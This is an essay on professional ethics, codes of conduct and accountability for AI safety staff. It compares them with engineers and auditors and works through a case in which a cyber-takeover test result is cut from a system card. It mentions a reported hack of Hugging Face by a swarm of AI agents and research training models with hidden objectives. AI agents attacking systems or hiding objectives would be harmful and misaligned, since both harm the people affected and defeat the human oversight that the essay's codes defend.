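# Professional ethics, codes of conduct and accountability for AI safety staff

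## What a profession is, and who AI safety staff are

AI safety staff are people whose job is to find, reduce or report the dangers of AI systems. Many work for frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work in government institutes or in outside organisations that test the developers' models. Their findings can affect whether a company releases a model, how it restricts the model's use and how much the public learns about the risks.

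Professional ethics concerns the duties that people take on with an occupation, beyond those they have as private persons, such as a doctor's duty to keep a patient's secrets or an engineer's duty to refuse to sign plans for an unsafe bridge. In the older professions, institutions define and enforce these duties. The state licenses practitioners, an association writes down what they owe to the public, and a board can end the career of someone who breaks the rules. AI safety staff have no licence, no binding code of their own and no such board. When an evaluator finds a dangerous ability in a model and a manager wants to release the model anyway, they settle the matter under an employment contract, company policy and whatever law protects whistleblowers. How much of the older professions' system would suit AI safety staff depends on what one takes a profession to be and on what the staff do.

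### The work

Alignment researchers study how to make a model pursue the goals its makers intend. One of them might train a model to have a hidden objective, then test whether colleagues who have not been told the objective can uncover it with their inspection methods. Dangerous-capability evaluators measure what a model could do if someone misused it or if it acted on its own. An evaluator might set up a simulated company network, give the model an ordinary employee's password and record how many of the steps towards full control of the network it completes.

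Staff who build safeguards try to keep users from getting at a model's dangerous abilities. Typically, they train a classifier, a second and usually smaller model that screens requests and answers and blocks help with biological weapons, and then decide how strict to make it. A stricter setting stops more of the people it is meant to stop but also turns away more vaccine researchers. System-card writers compile everyone's results into the safety report that a developer publishes with a model, which takes judgment. For example, if the evaluators tested an early version of the model and the company then trained it further, the writer has to decide whether to say so in the summary, in an appendix or not at all.

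Government institutes also test models and do research. At the UK's AI Security Institute, for example, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving sketched an alignment safety case in 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Theirs relies on "debate", a method in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Third-party evaluators outside both the companies and government do similar testing. Staff at METR, an American non-profit, time skilled people on software tasks and then test which of those tasks a model can finish.

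In *Going pro?*, Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025) study the AI assurance industry, the people who measure, evaluate and communicate how trustworthy AI systems are. They call an assessment first-party when a company examines its own products, second-party when the assessor has a contract with the company, and third-party only when there is no contract between them. They acknowledge that the line between second-party and third-party is often unclear in practice. By their definition, an outside evaluator who works under contract to a developer and depends on it for access to the model is a second party.

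### How many people do it

Nobody keeps a register of AI safety staff, so every figure is an outsider's estimate. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed one: about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy, or 1,100 in all. A full-time equivalent is one person's full working time, however many people share it. The technical figure comes from a spreadsheet of 67 active organisations. For each one, the compiler looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and published research, then made what he described as an intuitive guess.

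The count included teams that worked full-time on safety but excluded researchers who split their week between safety and ordinary product evaluation. Readers soon named organisations that the search had missed. One reader noticed that each revision had raised the figures for past years and inferred that the current total might be too low by half or more. The estimator's earlier figure for 2022 was only 400 people, but he had since added organisations to his list, so growth accounts for only part of the apparent near-tripling.

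Counts inside the companies are even rougher. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) offered a "rough estimate" that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary of the column, gives her numbers as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent. Mentat fairly objects that the column leaves "safety" undefined and adds a team of two or three at xAI to about 200 people at OpenAI as if the two groups were comparable.

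The choice of denominator matters as much. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, puts the number of researchers at the top AI companies on the order of 5,000, extrapolating in part from published contributor lists such as the 1,135 names on Google's Gemini 1.5 report. As a share of researchers instead of all employees, Olson's 373 would be more than 7 per cent. Neither percentage deserves much weight, but the estimates do support a rough range of a few hundred to a few thousand people, depending on who is counted.

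That is very small for a profession. The UK's medical register alone lists more than 300,000 doctors. An occupation of one or two thousand people would struggle to pay for its own examinations, and a disciplinary panel would have trouble finding members who had never worked with the accused.

### Three accounts of a profession

Sociologists have defined professions in ways that lead to quite different expectations of a new occupation. The oldest approach is to list traits, and Ernest Greenwood's *Attributes of a Profession* (1957) is a well-known example. Most such lists include specialised knowledge, controlled entry, a declared duty to the public and the power to discipline members. Harold Wilensky's *The Professionalization of Everyone?* (1964) put the traits into a typical historical order. People start doing the work full-time, then found training schools, form an association and press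 for legal protection. A formal code of ethics tends to come late.

On this view, AI safety is at an early stage of becoming a profession. Its staff have full-time work and a growing set of training programmes, and one would expect an association, a campaign for legal recognition and a code to follow. The approach is weak because it describes only the occupations that became professions. Many others have acquired long training and a formal code without becoming professions in the way that medicine is, and a checklist does not explain why.

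Magali Sarfatti Larson and Eliot Freidson explained professions in terms of power. In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Larson described a profession as a project in which members of an occupation organise to turn scarce knowledge into income and standing. To do so, they have to standardise their training, so that customers know what they are buying, and persuade the state to keep everyone else out of the market. Freidson, who studied doctors in *Profession of Medicine* (1970), argued that the decisive feature is autonomy. With the state's backing, doctors control the content of their own work, and outsiders do not get to judge it. On this view, traits such as a code of ethics serve partly to justify the monopoly.

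If Larson and Freidson are right, AI safety needs some control over its labour supply and an ally in the state to become a profession, not just merit and good intentions. Control over labour will be hard to get, because a handful of frontier developers are the main buyers of the work and also own the models on which people learn to do it. The likely result is a weak profession, with codes that employers can ignore. On their account, a strong profession also carries a risk, because it may restrict entry to protect its members' pay or to keep out its critics.

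The people Groves and colleagues interviewed named regulation and market demand as the likely drivers of professionalisation, the process by which an occupation acquires the features of a profession. The evidence is modest. It comes from 15 interviews with people in and around AI assurance, some chosen for their experience of training and certification, a business that stands to gain from professionalisation. It also concerns the assurance industry as a whole, most of which never works on frontier models. In *Could regulating the creators deliver trustworthy AI?*, Ní Fhaoláin and Hines (2020) describe another route to state backing. Governments have increasingly stepped in where an occupation's self-regulation has failed, which produces what the paper calls "regulated self-regulation". If AI follows that pattern, an accident might do more to create the profession than organising by its members.

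Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) defines a profession as an occupation that holds a "jurisdiction", an accepted claim to a certain kind of problem. Occupations compete for jurisdictions in the workplace, before the public and in law, and one's gain is usually another's loss. The winner tends to have abstract knowledge that lets it define the problem as well as treat it, as psychiatrists did when they redescribed forms of unhappiness as illness. New technology keeps this competition going by creating tasks that no occupation yet controls and eliminating others.

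Deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is such a task. Abbott's theory predicts that safety researchers, the engineers who build the models, cybersecurity specialists, auditors, lawyers and compliance officers will compete for control of it, and there are signs that they do. The interviewees in *Going pro?* agreed that an assurance professional needs technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but they disagreed about how to put these into practice and who should certify or accredit professionals. Each of these competences is already associated with an existing occupation. Abbott also allowed for outcomes short of full control, including an advisory jurisdiction, in which one group interprets and another decides. This describes the present position of most safety staff at frontier developers fairly well, since they report and recommend, and executives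 decide whether to release the model.

Of the three accounts, Abbott's is the most useful for AI safety. As long as safety staff have no authority to make any decision, whether outsiders respect them is secondary.

### The traits, one by one

Licensing, certification and accreditation are easy to confuse. Licensing makes it illegal to do certain work without permission. Certification recognises a person's competence, usually after training and an examination, but people can legally do the work without it. Accreditation is an official body's confirmation that an organisation is competent to test, audit or certify. In Britain, that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service.

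AI safety staff have some of the specialised knowledge that a profession requires. Few outsiders could run the tests described above or interpret the results. But a profession also needs knowledge that schools can teach and others can independently check, and much of this field's knowledge does not yet meet that standard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for frontier AI, lists work on alignment safety cases by the AI Security Institute, the research groups Apollo Research and Redwood Research, and frontier companies. It finds that none of the cited work has been formally peer reviewed, probably because the field works to such short deadlines. Unreviewed work can still be correct, but it gives a court or licensing board little settled doctrine against which to judge a practitioner.

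AI safety work has no controlled entry. Anyone an employer hires may do it, and no title or task is reserved for people with training. Competitive fellowships and demanding interviews keep the numbers down, but funders and employers set those standards and can change them when they please. California now has a legal definition of employees who assess catastrophic risk, but lawmakers wrote it to protect people who report danger, and it doesn't set qualifications for the job.

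AI safety staff have only partly declared a duty to the public. Many say they do the work for the public's sake, and some computing associations, including the ACM and the IEEE, have general codes of ethics for their members. There are also voluntary pledges, such as OCTAI's *Oxford Oath and open letter text*, a public draft oath from a group at Oxford University. It begins from a commitment to "the dignity and worth of every natural human person". People can already sign a letter of support, and the organisers intend to let them formally profess the oath later. But the occupation has no common declaration, and nobody has to make one to work in it.

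AI safety staff have no professional system for disciplining their own members. The closest equivalent is in bodies such as ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes audit rules for AI systems. Under ForHumanity's *Code of Conduct*, its executive director, in consultation with the board, can warn or exclude the fellows and contributors who donate their time. An excluded person loses an account and a community, whereas a doctor struck off by a medical board has to stop practising.

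The table sets these findings beside three established professions, as they work in the United States.

| | Medicine | Engineering | Financial auditing | AI safety staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Medical degree, supervised residency | Accredited degree, examinations, years of supervised practice | Accounting education, uniform examination | Partial: real expertise, little settled doctrine |
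| Entry | State licence for all who practise | State licence to offer services to the public; most engineers employed in industry need none | State licence to sign an audit opinion | Absent: employers decide |
| Declared duty | To the patient first | Public safety "paramount" | To investors and the public, although the client pays | Partial: general codes and voluntary pledges |
| Discipline | State medical boards | State engineering boards | State boards, and a federal oversight board for auditors of listed companies | Absent |
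| Reserved task | Prescribing, surgery | Sealing plans for public works | Opinion on a listed company's accounts | None |

AI safety staff look more like engineers, who mostly work as employees on products that many people build together. Outside evaluators look like auditors, who scrutinize their own clients. Medicine, the usual model in discussions of professions, is probably the least apt one here.

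The bottom row matters most, and Ní Fhaoláin and Hines wanted to fill that gap. They proposed a regulated profession of "AI Architect", whose members would certify AI products much as chartered civil engineers certify structures. They wanted to regulate the conduct of individuals instead of the product because, they argued, a profession can amend its code faster than a legislature can amend a statute. They also wanted to strengthen employees' bargaining position. They argued that a software engineer who objects to an unsafe practice has very few options, whereas an architect whose accreditation is at stake can tell the employer that they cannot sign, and the company cannot get its stamp of trustworthiness without a signature.

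This is an argument by analogy, which Ní Fhaoláin and Hines did not test. It also depends on the law or customers requiring the stamp, which the profession does not control. Without that requirement, a company with a reluctant architect can proceed without the architect or the stamp. Evaluators of a frontier model also have no calculation to sign that is comparable to a civil engineer's calculation of whether a beam will hold.

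### Four things called codes

Much confusion about codes in AI arises because people use the word "code" for documents written by different groups for different people. A code for practitioners sets out what members of an occupation owe to others, whoever employs them. Engineers have such codes, but AI safety staff have none for their occupation. A company's conduct policy sets rules for its employees, and the company can rewrite it. Google's code of conduct, with its old motto "don't be evil", is an example. An employee who breaks such a policy answers to the employer, so the policy gives little protection to someone whose complaint is about the employer.

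A government code of practice places obligations on companies, not on the safety staff who may do most of the work of meeting it. When the European Union began drawing up its code for general-purpose AI, the European Commission's *Have Your Say on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI* described it as a central tool for model providers to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law.

Some codes of conduct cover AI models rather than people. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) covers Microsoft's in-house "MAI" models, though its title is easy to misread as referring to a code for staff. Microsoft published the draft on 14 September 2026, and Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, gives its length as 37 pages. In a Reuters interview carried by The Indian Express, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, described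 it as a constitution of sorts for future models. He also called the July 2026 hack of the software platform Hugging Face by a swarm of some 700 OpenAI agents "a warning shot".

Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that Microsoft's code for its AI models ranks above the policies of the operator, the organisation that deploys a model, and that the operator's policies rank above the user's instructions. Operators and users can adjust a good deal, but they cannot switch off the "Absolute Constraints" or the "Human Control Requirements". The constraints rule out help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and child sexual abuse material, among other things. Under the control requirements, a model must accept interruption, correction and shutdown, stay within its authorised scope, refrain from widening its own access,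 leave its traces open to human auditors and stop when its authorisation runs out. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft's new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model that can finish a task only by breaking a rule should fail the task.

Some of Microsoft's rules for its models resemble a code for human professionals. Engineering codes also include a rule that outranks the client's wishes, and they expect engineers to work within their authority and be candid with auditors. The most important difference for safety staff is that a professional code is supposed to give its members grounds to resist an employer who orders something dangerous. Microsoft's models may decline a forbidden task, but they may never resist correction by the company, which also wrote the rules. This is a sensible restriction on a machine whose judgement nobody can yet verify, but it would be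 strange to impose it on the person who inspects the machine.

The draft will still shape the work of Microsoft's staff, because it is meant partly for the teams that train the models, and somebody will have to test whether the models comply. Much is left to settle. ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* reports that Microsoft's consultation asked how to be more concrete about "human flourishing" and where the wording is too loose to evaluate. Infobae's *Microsoft comparte el Código de Conducta* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying that the code does not replace internal or external safety, legal or governance processes, so the company's existing processes still apply to what an employee should do when a model fails the test and a manager wants to ship it.

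Other developers decide for themselves what such documents say. In the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, Anthropic says it is deeply uncertain whether Claude could have moral status, while Microsoft states in its draft that its models are not conscious and rejects the idea that they might deserve welfare or rights. When Microsoft published the draft, it had not trained any of its current models on it. The company allowed six weeks for public comment and promised a revised version towards the end of 2026, for use in model development from 2027. It has not yet published that revision.

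## Whom safety staff owe a duty to, and what a code of ethics adds

Safety staff owe their employers loyalty under contract. It is less clear whether they also owe a duty to the public, and whether writing that duty down would change anyone's behaviour. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) makes the best-known sceptical argument about written principles in AI. At the time, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, and many had converged on principles close to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt asked whether principles could do for AI what they had done for medicine.

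He thought not, because AI development lacks four things that medicine has: common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability. In medicine, these help a principle such as "do no harm" affect what a doctor does. Without them, he argued, agreement on principles hides disagreement about what to do and may give the public false assurance.

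Mittelstadt wrote about AI developers in general, including people who build hiring tools and credit scores. Safety staff are a much narrower group, and his premises do not hold equally well for them.

### Common aims and fiduciary duties

Doctors share the aim of improving the patient's health, and the law gives them a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests before their own. Mittelstadt found nothing comparable in AI. Developers build for whoever is buying, under pressure to cut costs, and the people a system affects are often not the customers. For example, a defendant rated as likely to reoffend by a court's software did not choose that software. Mittelstadt wrote that companies and their employees have their principal fiduciary duties towards shareholders. This is slightly imprecise legally, since directors owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders while an ordinary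 employee owes loyalty to the employer, but neither duty puts the public first.

Mittelstadt's point about common aims is mostly wrong for safety staff, whose job is to find and reduce dangers. They disagree about which dangers matter most, and some doubt that anyone should be building frontier models at all, but they share more of a purpose than the developers he had in mind.

The point about fiduciary duties is right, because safety staff have no equivalent of a doctor's patient. Anthropic and OpenAI's main operating company are public benefit corporations, which must balance profit against a stated public benefit, but this duty falls on their directors, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue to enforce it. It would also be hard to give safety staff a fiduciary duty to the public. A fiduciary needs to know whose interests to serve, and the public includes both the vaccine researcher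 blocked by a strict classifier and the people the classifier protects from a biological weapon. Safety staff could not resolve that conflict by ceasing to serve one group, as a lawyer can by withdrawing from a case.

A profession can owe a duty to the public without a fiduciary relationship to anyone in it. Engineers, for example, are paid by a client to design a bridge that strangers will drive over. Schwartz (2017), in *Engineering Society Codes of Ethics*, wrote that lawyers, doctors and clergy owe their primary obligation to the client, the patient or the laity, whereas an engineer's principal responsibility is to the health, safety and welfare of the public. Auditors are in a similar position, because a company pays them to examine accounts that investors will rely on. In *United States v. Arthur Young* (1984), the US Supreme Court described the auditor as a "public watchdog" who owes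 ultimate allegiance to the company's creditors and shareholders and to the investing public.

I think this reply refutes the first premise, but it doesn't show that such duties are easy to keep. Schwartz, who was general counsel of the National Society of Professional Engineers, acknowledged that the duty can put engineers in an untenable position between the public and their employer. He noted that many engineers have managers with no technical training. Auditors have more protection because a listed company needs their opinion, yet Arthur Andersen approved Enron's accounts for years before Enron collapsed in 2001. Safety staff lack the auditor's protection because no developer needs their signature to release a model.

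The auditor's duty of candour towards the people who rely on a report is probably the better model for most of what safety staff do. The readers of a system card include customers, regulators and outside researchers, most of whom cannot repeat the tests. A writer can tell whether a report would mislead these readers, but cannot tell when a duty to "protect humanity" has been met. The engineer's broader duty to act on a danger matters when an evaluator finds one that nobody outside the company could know about.

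### History, methods and accountability

Mittelstadt's second premise is that AI development, unlike medicine, has no history of turning disasters into specific duties. The American Medical Association's first code, in 1847, dealt only with professional conduct and took a paternalistic view of the patient's good. Respect for the patient's own choices came later, often after disasters. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed the Nazi experiments on prisoners, and American rules on research with human subjects followed the Tuskegee study, in which officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. AI developers come from many disciplines and work in large teams, so a failure can rarely be traced to one person (the "problem of many hands"). They seldom see the people they affect, and Mittelstadt cited research suggesting that such distance makes unethical conduct more likely.

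Safety staff have even less history than developers in general, so the premise holds for them. The point about distance applies only in part, because many of them spend their days watching a model attempt the very harm they want to prevent. But they lack feedback. A surgeon usually learns fairly soon whether an operation worked, while an evaluator who judged a small risk of catastrophe to be acceptable may never find out whether that was right. Norms will be slow to form if practitioners cannot learn from their outcomes. In the meantime, they can borrow some norms, such as security researchers' practice of telling a software maker about a flaw and allowing time to fix it before publishing.

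The third premise concerns methods. Many AI principles rely on what philosophers call essentially contested concepts, such as fairness and dignity, whose meaning reasonable people dispute. Two companies can both endorse fairness and then build incompatible systems. Turning a principle into a norm, and the norm into a technical requirement, takes a new decision each time, and Mittelstadt pointed out that consensus on the principle does not justify those decisions. Methods for building values into design existed, but researchers had mostly tried them in universities, where time and money were less limited.

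Safety staff have made more progress here than the developers he described. A frontier developer can start from the principle that its model should not help anyone cause mass casualties, set a threshold of dangerous ability, choose tests for it, and specify the safeguards it must have if the model crosses the threshold. This is the kind of translation he was asking for. It is still some way from a proven method, because the company sets the threshold and can change it, and nobody has shown that models that pass such tests cause less harm. People also disagree about what counts as "safe enough".

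Professions also work out what their principles mean by deciding cases. The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) has a Board of Ethical Review that applies its code to particular situations. NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* collects the published opinions, with a warning that those from before 1980 may no longer be valid because the code and the law have changed. Safety staff could easily copy this practice with a small panel, which would need neither a licence nor the state's permission. The panel could take anonymised questions, such as whether an evaluator should put their name to results after a developer halved the testing time, and publish its reasoning.

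The fourth premise, about accountability, applies fully to safety staff, who face neither the disciplinary boards nor the malpractice suits that doctors face. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems first, but he also warned against relying on individuals' ethics, arguing that codes for practitioners direct attention to employees' misconduct and away from organisations and their business models. This objection is serious for safety staff, because a company could advertise that its evaluators follow a strict code and then overrule them whenever it liked. A code for safety staff should therefore also bind the people who manage them.

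### Four existing codes

Safety staff who want a code today can join an association that has one. The main candidates are NSPE, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM (2018)), the engineering association IEEE, and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). AAAI adapted its code from ACM's in January 2019, and the clauses that matter here are nearly identical, except that "AI professional" replaces "computing professional".

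| | NSPE | ACM and AAAI | IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Engineers "shall hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public | The public good is "always the primary consideration" | Members agree to hold public safety paramount and to disclose dangers promptly |
| Honest reporting | Include all relevant and pertinent information; do not omit a material fact | Disclose capabilities, limitations and potential problems fully "to the appropriate parties" | Be honest and realistic in claims and estimates, based on available data |
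| Competence | Accept work only when qualified by education or experience | Tell the employer or client about any lack of expertise | Accept work only when qualified, or after disclosing limitations |
| Being overruled | If life or property is in danger, notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority | Report risks; if leaders do not act, whistleblowing "may be necessary" | No clause |

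The engineers' code, from NSPE, is the most exact, probably because its drafters had in mind people who sign drawings. It uses "shall" where the ACM and AAAI codes mostly use "should". If a client insists on plans that do not meet engineering standards, the engineer must refuse to sign them, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. That rule depends on published standards. None yet settles which tests a frontier model must pass before release, so safety staff lack the engineer's clearest ground for refusal.

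In the preamble to its code, ACM describes it as a basis for ethical decisions and "not an algorithm for solving ethical problems". Members are obliged to report signs of risk, but they should first assess the situation carefully because misguided reports can also do harm. Two provisions in the AAAI version seem especially relevant to frontier AI. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, its makers should reassess it frequently as it evolves in use or not deploy it. If no appropriate standard of care exists for systems on which society depends, AI professionals have a duty to see that someone develops one. Safety staff who belong to AAAI could reasonably read this duty as an instruction to write the missing standard themselves.

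The IEEE code is much shorter. It doesn't specify to whom members should disclose a danger, or what they should do after a manager rejects their advice. It does forbid retaliation against people who report a violation of the code, which would help a safety employee whose manager was also an IEEE member.

Codes can serve the people who write them as well as the public. NSPE once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that price competition would make engineering less safe. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978, and NSPE still notes under its code that a court had the ban rescinded as unlawful under antitrust law. Larson's account of professions would predict this kind of rule. If safety staff write a code, they should expect outsiders to ask which clauses protect the public and which protect the staff.

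### Who can enforce them

In engineering, the heaviest penalty is the loss of a state licence. As Schwartz explained, engineers can lose their licence for signing work outside their competence or work they did not control, and their society can also suspend or expel them. Societies can do no more than that, so an engineer without a licence has much less to fear from breaking the code and a weaker excuse to give an employer for following it.

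Under ACM's 2022 rules, anyone can submit a complaint about a member, normally within 180 days of the alleged violation. The chair of ACM's ethics committee decides whether to take it up. If an inquiry finds a violation and the member contests it, the case goes to ACM's Council, which can impose a sanction only if three-quarters of all its members vote for it. If the member accepts a sanction, the case goes to a panel of three instead. Sanctions range from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and include bans on attending conferences or publishing. A separate Appeals Committee now hears appeals.

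ACM has used these powers. In June 2021 its Council voted unanimously to revoke the membership of a University of Florida professor and banned him from ACM publications until 2036, as Communications of the ACM's *Upholding ACM's Principles* reports. He had interfered with peer review at several conferences, for example by passing reviewers' names to his student and having the student draft favourable reviews. The ban is a severe penalty for an academic, but the case concerned research integrity at conferences that ACM itself helps to run. A safety employee's complaint about a manager at a frontier developer would be very different, and ACM may decline complaints about a dispute in which another organisation has a more substantial interest, or which is already the subject of legal action or a government investigation. It also keeps its proceedings as confidential as it reasonably can.

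Since 2021, people have been able to report misconduct to IEEE anonymously, by telephone or through a web portal, up to five years after the event instead of two, and a dedicated committee reviews the reports, according to The Institute's *IEEE Revises Reporting Process for Professional Ethics Violations* (2021). AAAI's Executive Council can suspend or expel members who break its code. Losing membership of any of these associations would do little more than embarrass someone who works in a company and rarely publishes.

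### Whether codes change behaviour

The most direct evidence on computing comes from an experiment at North Carolina State University. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. They asked some participants to consider the ACM code, then asked everyone how they would respond to 11 short descriptions of ethical problems in software work. Those who had reviewed the code did not answer significantly differently from those who had not. In the university's announcement (NC State, 2018), Murphy-Hill called maintaining a robust code admirable but said the team could not find any effect on developers' decisions.

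This result deserves some weight, but less than it usually gets. With a sample of 168 people, the experiment would probably detect a large effect but could easily miss a small one. Reading a code once before a questionnaire is also a weak treatment compared with years of training in which teachers and colleagues refer to it. Mittelstadt, Hadley's *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022), and *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) all cite the experiment as evidence against relying on codes. There does not seem to be a direct replication.

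More importantly, the experiment did not test the situation in which safety staff would most need a code. The participants decided alone, with no manager telling them to do something else. Most people who write system cards already know that they should not mislead readers. A code might help them by giving them something to cite when they refuse an instruction to do so, and by making it harder for the manager to find a colleague who will agree. Testing this would require an experiment in which a superior gives a bad instruction and some participants can cite a rule that binds both them and the superior.

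It Will Never Work in Theory (2022), a site that summarises research on programming, reports that participants in the same study who knew of a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would engage in that practice. The sample for this comparison was very small, and people who follow such stories may already care more about ethics. If the finding held up, it would favour teaching safety staff through past failures rather than principles.

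Evidence from other occupations is similar. Mittelstadt summarised it as mixed, with practitioners often following a code to the letter or treating it as a checklist. The studies he cited as finding little effect included Brief and colleagues' (1996) experiments on fraudulent financial reporting. He also cited a meta-analysis of research on unethical decisions at work by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño (2010). He reported that the mere existence of a code had no detectable effect, while codes that organisations enforced and made part of their culture did reduce misconduct. Organisations that enforce their codes may well be better managed in other ways too, so enforcement may not explain all of the reduction, but none of this evidence suggests that publishing a code achieves much by itself.

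Vagueness is another likely cause of failure. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a study of software practitioners, notes that earlier research often found that ethical frameworks lacked guidance people could act on. This leaves room for "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to deflect criticism without changing anything. Hadley compared nine policies for responsible AI and ranked ethics statements below audits before deployment and accountability afterwards. I agree with that ranking for statements of principle, but a specific rule that someone enforces is closer to what Hadley means by accountability.

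### Two proposals for AI

Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, wants AI researchers to develop norms that they enforce on one another. In a Stanford HAI interview (*Rob Reich*, 2022), he compared AI with CRISPR, the gene-editing tool. Jennifer Doudna, one of its inventors, helped convene scientists and their professional societies, who adopted a moratorium on editing human eggs, sperm and embryos. When a researcher later edited embryos anyway, other scientists ostracised him, journals would not publish him, and the Chinese government imprisoned him. Reich doubted that anyone could name an AI scientist who had lost their standing in the field because of their model. He thought that a single company's code achieves little unless its practices spread to the whole industry, since other companies can continue the bad practice.

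The comparison supports only a modest claim, because the moratorium did not prevent the experiment and ostracism was only part of the punishment. Exclusion from journals and conferences also matters most to people who need to publish, whereas safety staff at a frontier developer need a job at one of a handful of companies. A refusal to hire them would hurt more, but employers control that sanction and might use it against the wrong person, such as an evaluator with a reputation for causing delays.

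In addition to norms, Reich called for outside auditing and for something like the institutional review boards that approve research on human subjects. One of his examples, a pilot project at Stanford, required researchers seeking grants to pass an Ethics and Society Review by a panel from several disciplines. Such a review is more likely to change behaviour than an appeal to conscience, because funding depends on passing it. The funders of much AI safety research outside the companies could set a similar condition, but they have no such leverage over the developers' own staff.

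The second proposal is a "Hinton Oath", named after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Suskind (2025) set it out in the TIME article *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here's What It Should Say*. Suskind, a surgeon, had the idea at the ceremony where her son began his medical training. The oath's nine promises include to improve human life, to be transparent about training data, to ask before deployment who benefits and who bears the risks, and not to create "tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed". She offered it as a starting point for people who know the field better.

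The oath has some problems as a starting point for safety staff. One promise is never to build systems designed to deceive, but alignment researchers do this when they train models with hidden objectives. Taken literally, the promise would forbid some of the most useful safety research. The oath also has no promise to report a danger, so an evaluator who stayed silent about a dangerous result would not break it. It has no guidance for engineers whose managers overrule them, and no means of enforcement. An oath may still strengthen a person's sense of belonging to a profession, the feeling that moved Suskind at the ceremony.

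### A result left out the day before launch

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on Wednesday. On Monday, evaluators test the final version on a simulated company network, and it gains full control in 3 of 20 attempts, which the previous model never did. The draft system card reports the result. On Tuesday afternoon, a manager tells the card's writer to remove the result because a fault in the test network may have made the task too easy. The card will keep its statement that the model's cyber risk is similar to its predecessor's.

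The manager may be sincere, since test environments do have faults and a misleading alarm would also be inaccurate. But without the result, the sentence about similar risk will make readers more confident than the company's own evaluators are.

Under the NSPE code, the writer's duty is fairly clear. Engineers must include all relevant and pertinent information in professional reports and may not make statements that omit a material fact. Leaving the result out would break both rules. The code is less clear about what the writer should do about the manager. The duty to notify another authority applies when someone overrules an engineer's judgement "under circumstances that endanger life or property". A 15 per cent success rate on a simulated network might or might not qualify, and the manager would surely say that it did not. The duty to withdraw does not cover a system card, because that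 duty concerns plans and specifications that fail to meet engineering standards.

ACM and AAAI members must not make deliberately misleading claims, which is a good reason to object to the sentence about similar risk. They also have a special responsibility to give objective and credible evaluations to users and the public, among others. But they owe full disclosure of a system's problems only to "the appropriate parties". If the executives have seen the result, the manager can argue that the appropriate parties already know. The writer could reply that the public is also an appropriate party when the document is addressed to it, and neither code settles the argument.

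An IEEE member must be honest and realistic in stating claims based on available data, which here include Monday's test. The code gives the writer no further help, because it has no procedure for disagreement. ACM's *Software Engineering Code of Ethics and Professional Practice* comes closer to what safety staff need. Under it, engineers may approve software only if they have a well-founded belief that it is safe, and they must disclose dangers to "appropriate persons or authorities". But the system-card writer doesn't approve the software, and the phrase about authorities doesn't make clear whom to tell, a weakness Schwartz found in many engineering codes.

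All these codes favour including the result, and an honest writer would hardly have needed them to see that. They are silent on what the writer needs to know on Tuesday afternoon. That includes whether a doubtful result counts as material, who else in the company must hear the objection before the launch, and which outside body to tell if the objection fails. A code for safety staff could fill the gap with a clause like this:

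> A member who writes, reviews or approves a public safety report shall include every test result that a careful reader would need to judge the system's risk, and shall state any doubt about a result beside it. The member may withhold details that would help someone cause harm, but the report shall disclose that the result exists, what kind of risk it concerns and who decided to withhold the details. A member instructed to omit such a result shall object in writing, before release, to the person who gave the instruction and to the person who decides on the release. If the instruction stands, the member shall stop work on the report, refuse to put their name to it and notify [a named outside body] within [a fixed number of days]. No member shall give such an instruction or penalise a colleague for objecting.

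In the example, the writer would offer to report the 3 successes in 20 attempts, add that a fault may have made the task easier, and promise the corrected figure when the evaluators have it. The writer would also have to remove the sentence about similar risk, or at least add that it is in doubt. These changes need not delay the launch, and a manager whose only worry is accuracy has little reason to refuse them. If the manager does refuse, the writer would take the objection to the executive who decides on the release, since that person may not have known about the instruction.

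One drawback of the clause is that nervous writers might report every test, and evaluators of a frontier model run so many that readers could miss the important results as easily as if they had been left out. The phrase "a careful reader" also requires judgement, although auditors work with a similar idea of materiality, and a review board could build up a record of cases. The name of the outside body is blank because it depends on the country and on which body has a duty to act on such a report.

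The code's most serious weakness is that it binds only members of the association, and rewording it can't fix that. If the writer steps aside on Tuesday afternoon, the manager can give the draft to someone who never joined, and the system card will appear on Wednesday without the result. To prevent that, the developer would have to promise, or the law would have to require, that a person bound by the code signs every system card before release.

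## Training, certification and licensing

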